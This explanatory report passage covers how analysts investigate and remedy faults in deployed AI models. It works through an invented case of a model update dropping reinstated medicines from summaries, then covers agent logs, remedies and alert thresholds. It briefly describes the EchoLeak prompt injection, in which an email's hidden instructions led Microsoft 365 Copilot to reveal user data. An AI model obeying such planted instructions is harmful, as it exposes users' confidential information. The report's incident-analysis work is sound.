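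Next, the analysts want to run the failing inputs through every application that summarises with M, but they can't send patients' records to a letting agent's software, so they write artificial documents with the same pattern. For each application, they write 20 documents in which an item is withdrawn and reinstated, and 20 matching ones in which it is never withdrawn. They run each document 25 times, which gives 500 runs for each cell of the table.

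| Runs out of 500 that lose the item | Reinstated item, previous version of M | Reinstated item, current version | Item never withdrawn, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's discharge letters | 9 | 91 | 5 |
| Clinic's note writer | 11 | 87 | 6 |
| Letting agent's lease summaries | 8 | 84 | 4 |
| M alone, with a plain request to summarise | 10 | 88 | 5 |

The current version loses reinstated items about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for the previous version. It does so in every application and without one, so the cause is almost certainly the update. Because 25 runs of one document tend to resemble each other, the analysts also check that the failure rate rose for most of the 20 documents, not just two or three.

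Tests before release could miss the fault because it is rare. If one document in 3,500 contains a reinstated item, an 18% failure rate on those documents means about one loss in 20,000 summaries.

Other results would have suggested other causes.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both versions fail in every application | An older weakness in the model, or something that all the applications share |
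| One application fails with both versions, and the model alone does not | That application's prompt or software |
| One application fails, but only with the current version | The update and that application's prompt or software in combination |
| The model's drafts are right, but people receive wrong summaries | Staff edits, or the way people use the tool |

Swapping the prompts of two applications shows whether a fault lies in the prompt or the software, because a fault in the prompt will move with it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a fault traced to a prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to Grok's system prompt.

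The way people use a system can also be the cause. Some users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol used up their allowance too quickly. OpenAI said that the settings that used the most allowance had been too easy to select, and that the app hadn't clearly shown how they affected the limits. It started changing the defaults, which required no change to the model.

### What would clear the model

M would be ruled out as the cause of these cases if only the hospital's tool failed, if it failed with both versions, and if the logs showed that the software had cut off each record before the entry restarting the medicine. The flag would then go to the company that supplies the tool.

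A test in which nothing fails is weaker evidence. No losses in 500 independent runs would suggest that the failure rate on such documents is below about 0.6%, but the analysts might have guessed the wrong trigger. They should then record the failure as not reproduced and keep watching, as the European regulator does with some drug signals.

If rival models lost reinstated items just as often, M would still have the fault. The other models would share it, and M's high ratio would have some other explanation, such as more customers who summarise long records.

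### When the system acts through tools

Rerunning an input is harder when the system is an agent, which carries out tasks itself using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. The database limits how many requests it accepts, so the lookup sometimes fails and the agent gives generic advice instead. An investigator who reran the conversation when the database was less busy would find nothing wrong.

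One framework sorts the causes of an incident into three groups that form a chain. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, its prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the conditions of one use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that follow, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan. An incident usually has causes at more than one point in the chain, so it may have more than one possible fix.

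| Evidence | What it includes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and times | The step at which the agent went wrong, and what it had just read |
| System details | Exact version, settings, change logs, and access for reruns | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
| Tool information | Tools and versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Whether a tool failed, or let the agent do more than its task required |

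The written reasoning is often the most direct clue, but it doesn't always match what led the model to act.

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of investigating an incident from the public record. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public record that Copilot's filters had let the email through, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate without the logs and change records.

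Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and by agreement stored nothing for some approved customers. In the earlier example, the patient with the missing blood thinner had her stroke five weeks after the letter, so a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted before then. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies extend storage when an investigation needs it, and keep logs for longer where agents do riskier things, such as helping with financial decisions. A scheme should ask the deployer and developer to preserve the log on the day a report arrives, before anyone has decided whether the report matters.

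### Choosing a remedy

| Action | Who can take it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous version | The developer, or a deployer if the old version is still on offer | Old faults come back |
| Change the prompt | The application's maker | May cover some forms of the fault and miss others |
| Filter or reshape the input | The application's maker | Every application needs its own fix |
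| Warn users | Anyone who can reach them | Busy people forget warnings |
| Withdraw one use | The application's maker or the deployer | People lose a function that usually works |
| Retrain the model | The developer | Slow, and may create new faults |

Kellogg and colleagues advise trying changes to prompts, tools and reference databases before changing the model. When the problem comes from how people use the system, they suggest improving the interface or training staff.

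A developer can withdraw one use of a model without withdrawing the model. In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that could create pictures of people from their public Instagram accounts unless they had opted out. Arora (2026) reports in *Meta removes controversial AI image feature from Instagram days after launch* that Meta removed that function after complaints and kept the rest of the generator available. Gulf News' *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* calls the removal a pause and adds that Meta did not say whether the function would return.

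In the invented case, the hospital acts first, changing its software to send M the current medicine list along with the record and telling doctors to check any medicine that a patient had paused. The developer could return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but customers would lose whatever else the update improved. The developer decides to retrain M instead and keeps the old version available until the new one is ready.

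Both fixes need to be tested on new documents and checked for side effects. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI's note on the update gave no comparison showing that flattery had decreased.

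After the fix, the analysts keep counting M's omission cases, which had been arriving at about five a month since the update. At that rate, a month with none would happen less than one time in a hundred. They count cases by incident date and wait for late reports. A brief rise in reports doesn't alarm them, because a warning prompts people to look back through old letters.

### Telling the other deployers

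The hospital that found the fault doesn't know who else uses M. The developer knows which companies call the model directly and can warn them all, but each company must then warn its own customers. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, so a public notice may be the only way to reach the people running them.

The European Medicines Agency publishes its safety committee's recommendations every month and translates new product wording into all the EU's official languages. For urgent matters, it can arrange a letter to health professionals, as it did in 2025 over a blood disorder caused by the antipsychotic clozapine. The committee also deals with related drugs together, as when it recommended new wording on skin reactions around tattoos for six similar cancer drugs.

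An AI scheme could publish a similar list, sorted by capability. A notice that reads "M, version of June 1, summarising, loses items that were withdrawn and reinstated" would be useful to a letting agent who wouldn't read a bulletin about blood thinners. Each notice should include the test documents and any workaround, so that deployers can check their own products. Security flaws like EchoLeak are an exception, because publishing details before a fix helps attackers.

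Williams and Scurrell would also send findings to sector regulators and national cybersecurity bodies. A hospital has to notify all staff, because Kellogg and colleagues warn that some people build their own uses of a model by refining prompts and never report them to the organisation.

### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold for acting on reports reduces false alarms but increases delay. Suppose a fault harms 20 people a month and one in ten of them reports it, so two reports arrive each month. On average, the third report arrives after six weeks and the tenth after five months. Waiting for ten reports instead of three would mean about 70 more people are harmed.

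A low threshold takes up staff time, since more tests mean more false flags. If a first check takes four hours and three flags in a hundred are genuine, roughly the share of potential signals that reached the European committee, staff spend about 130 hours on each genuine fault. If catching it a month earlier spares 20 people, that is less than seven hours per person, which is worth spending on a missed blood thinner but probably not on a clumsy sentence. The calculation ignores fatigue. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to review their alert settings periodically, because people who see too many false alarms start to overlook real ones.

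It makes sense to require more evidence for actions that would do more harm if they turned out to be mistaken. Reading reports is private and takes little effort, so three reports are enough to start, or one if somebody has died. Asking the developer for logs and test runs can wait until an analyst has read the reports and still thinks the problem may be real. A public warning may lead people to give up a tool that helps them, so it should normally wait until someone has reproduced the failure. An exception is a severe harm that the developer won't help to investigate. Sequential tests let an analyst check after every report without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm beyond a set limit, but somebody still has to choose that limit.

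### When the developer declines to act

A developer may have a fair reason to refuse, such as when retraining M would make it worse at something more important. It may also dispute the evidence, for example by attributing an ROR of 2.65 to biased reporting, and it may be right. It is much harder to dismiss a set of documents that anyone with access can run and on which the current version fails nine times as often as the previous one.

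That comparison requires outputs from the old version, which the developer may have retired. A scheme should therefore run the same set of test documents through each new version on the day of release and keep the outputs.

European drug regulators don't rely on manufacturers to flag safety problems. Under a pilot programme that ran from February 2018 to the end of 2025, companies monitored the EU's database for selected drugs and submitted 61 signals as separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. In 2025 alone, the European Medicines Agency and national regulators confirmed 60. The low number from companies supports having someone other than the manufacturer screen the reports, though it doesn't show that companies hid anything, because they also report problems in other ways, such as periodic safety reports.

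Outside bodies have less power over AI developers. The EU's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but it will not be interested in an error like a lost lease clause. Elsewhere, the most effective pressure may come from deployers acting together, since a developer can ignore one hospital more easily than forty customers who send it the same documents that the model got wrong.

If that doesn't work, the hospital can move to another model, after checking on the test documents that it doesn't have the same fault. It can also switch the tool off, provided its doctors can still write good discharge letters themselves. Kellogg and colleagues recommend requiring staff to practise important tasks regularly without AI, partly because hospitals whose staff have lost the skill will struggle to take a failing model out of use.
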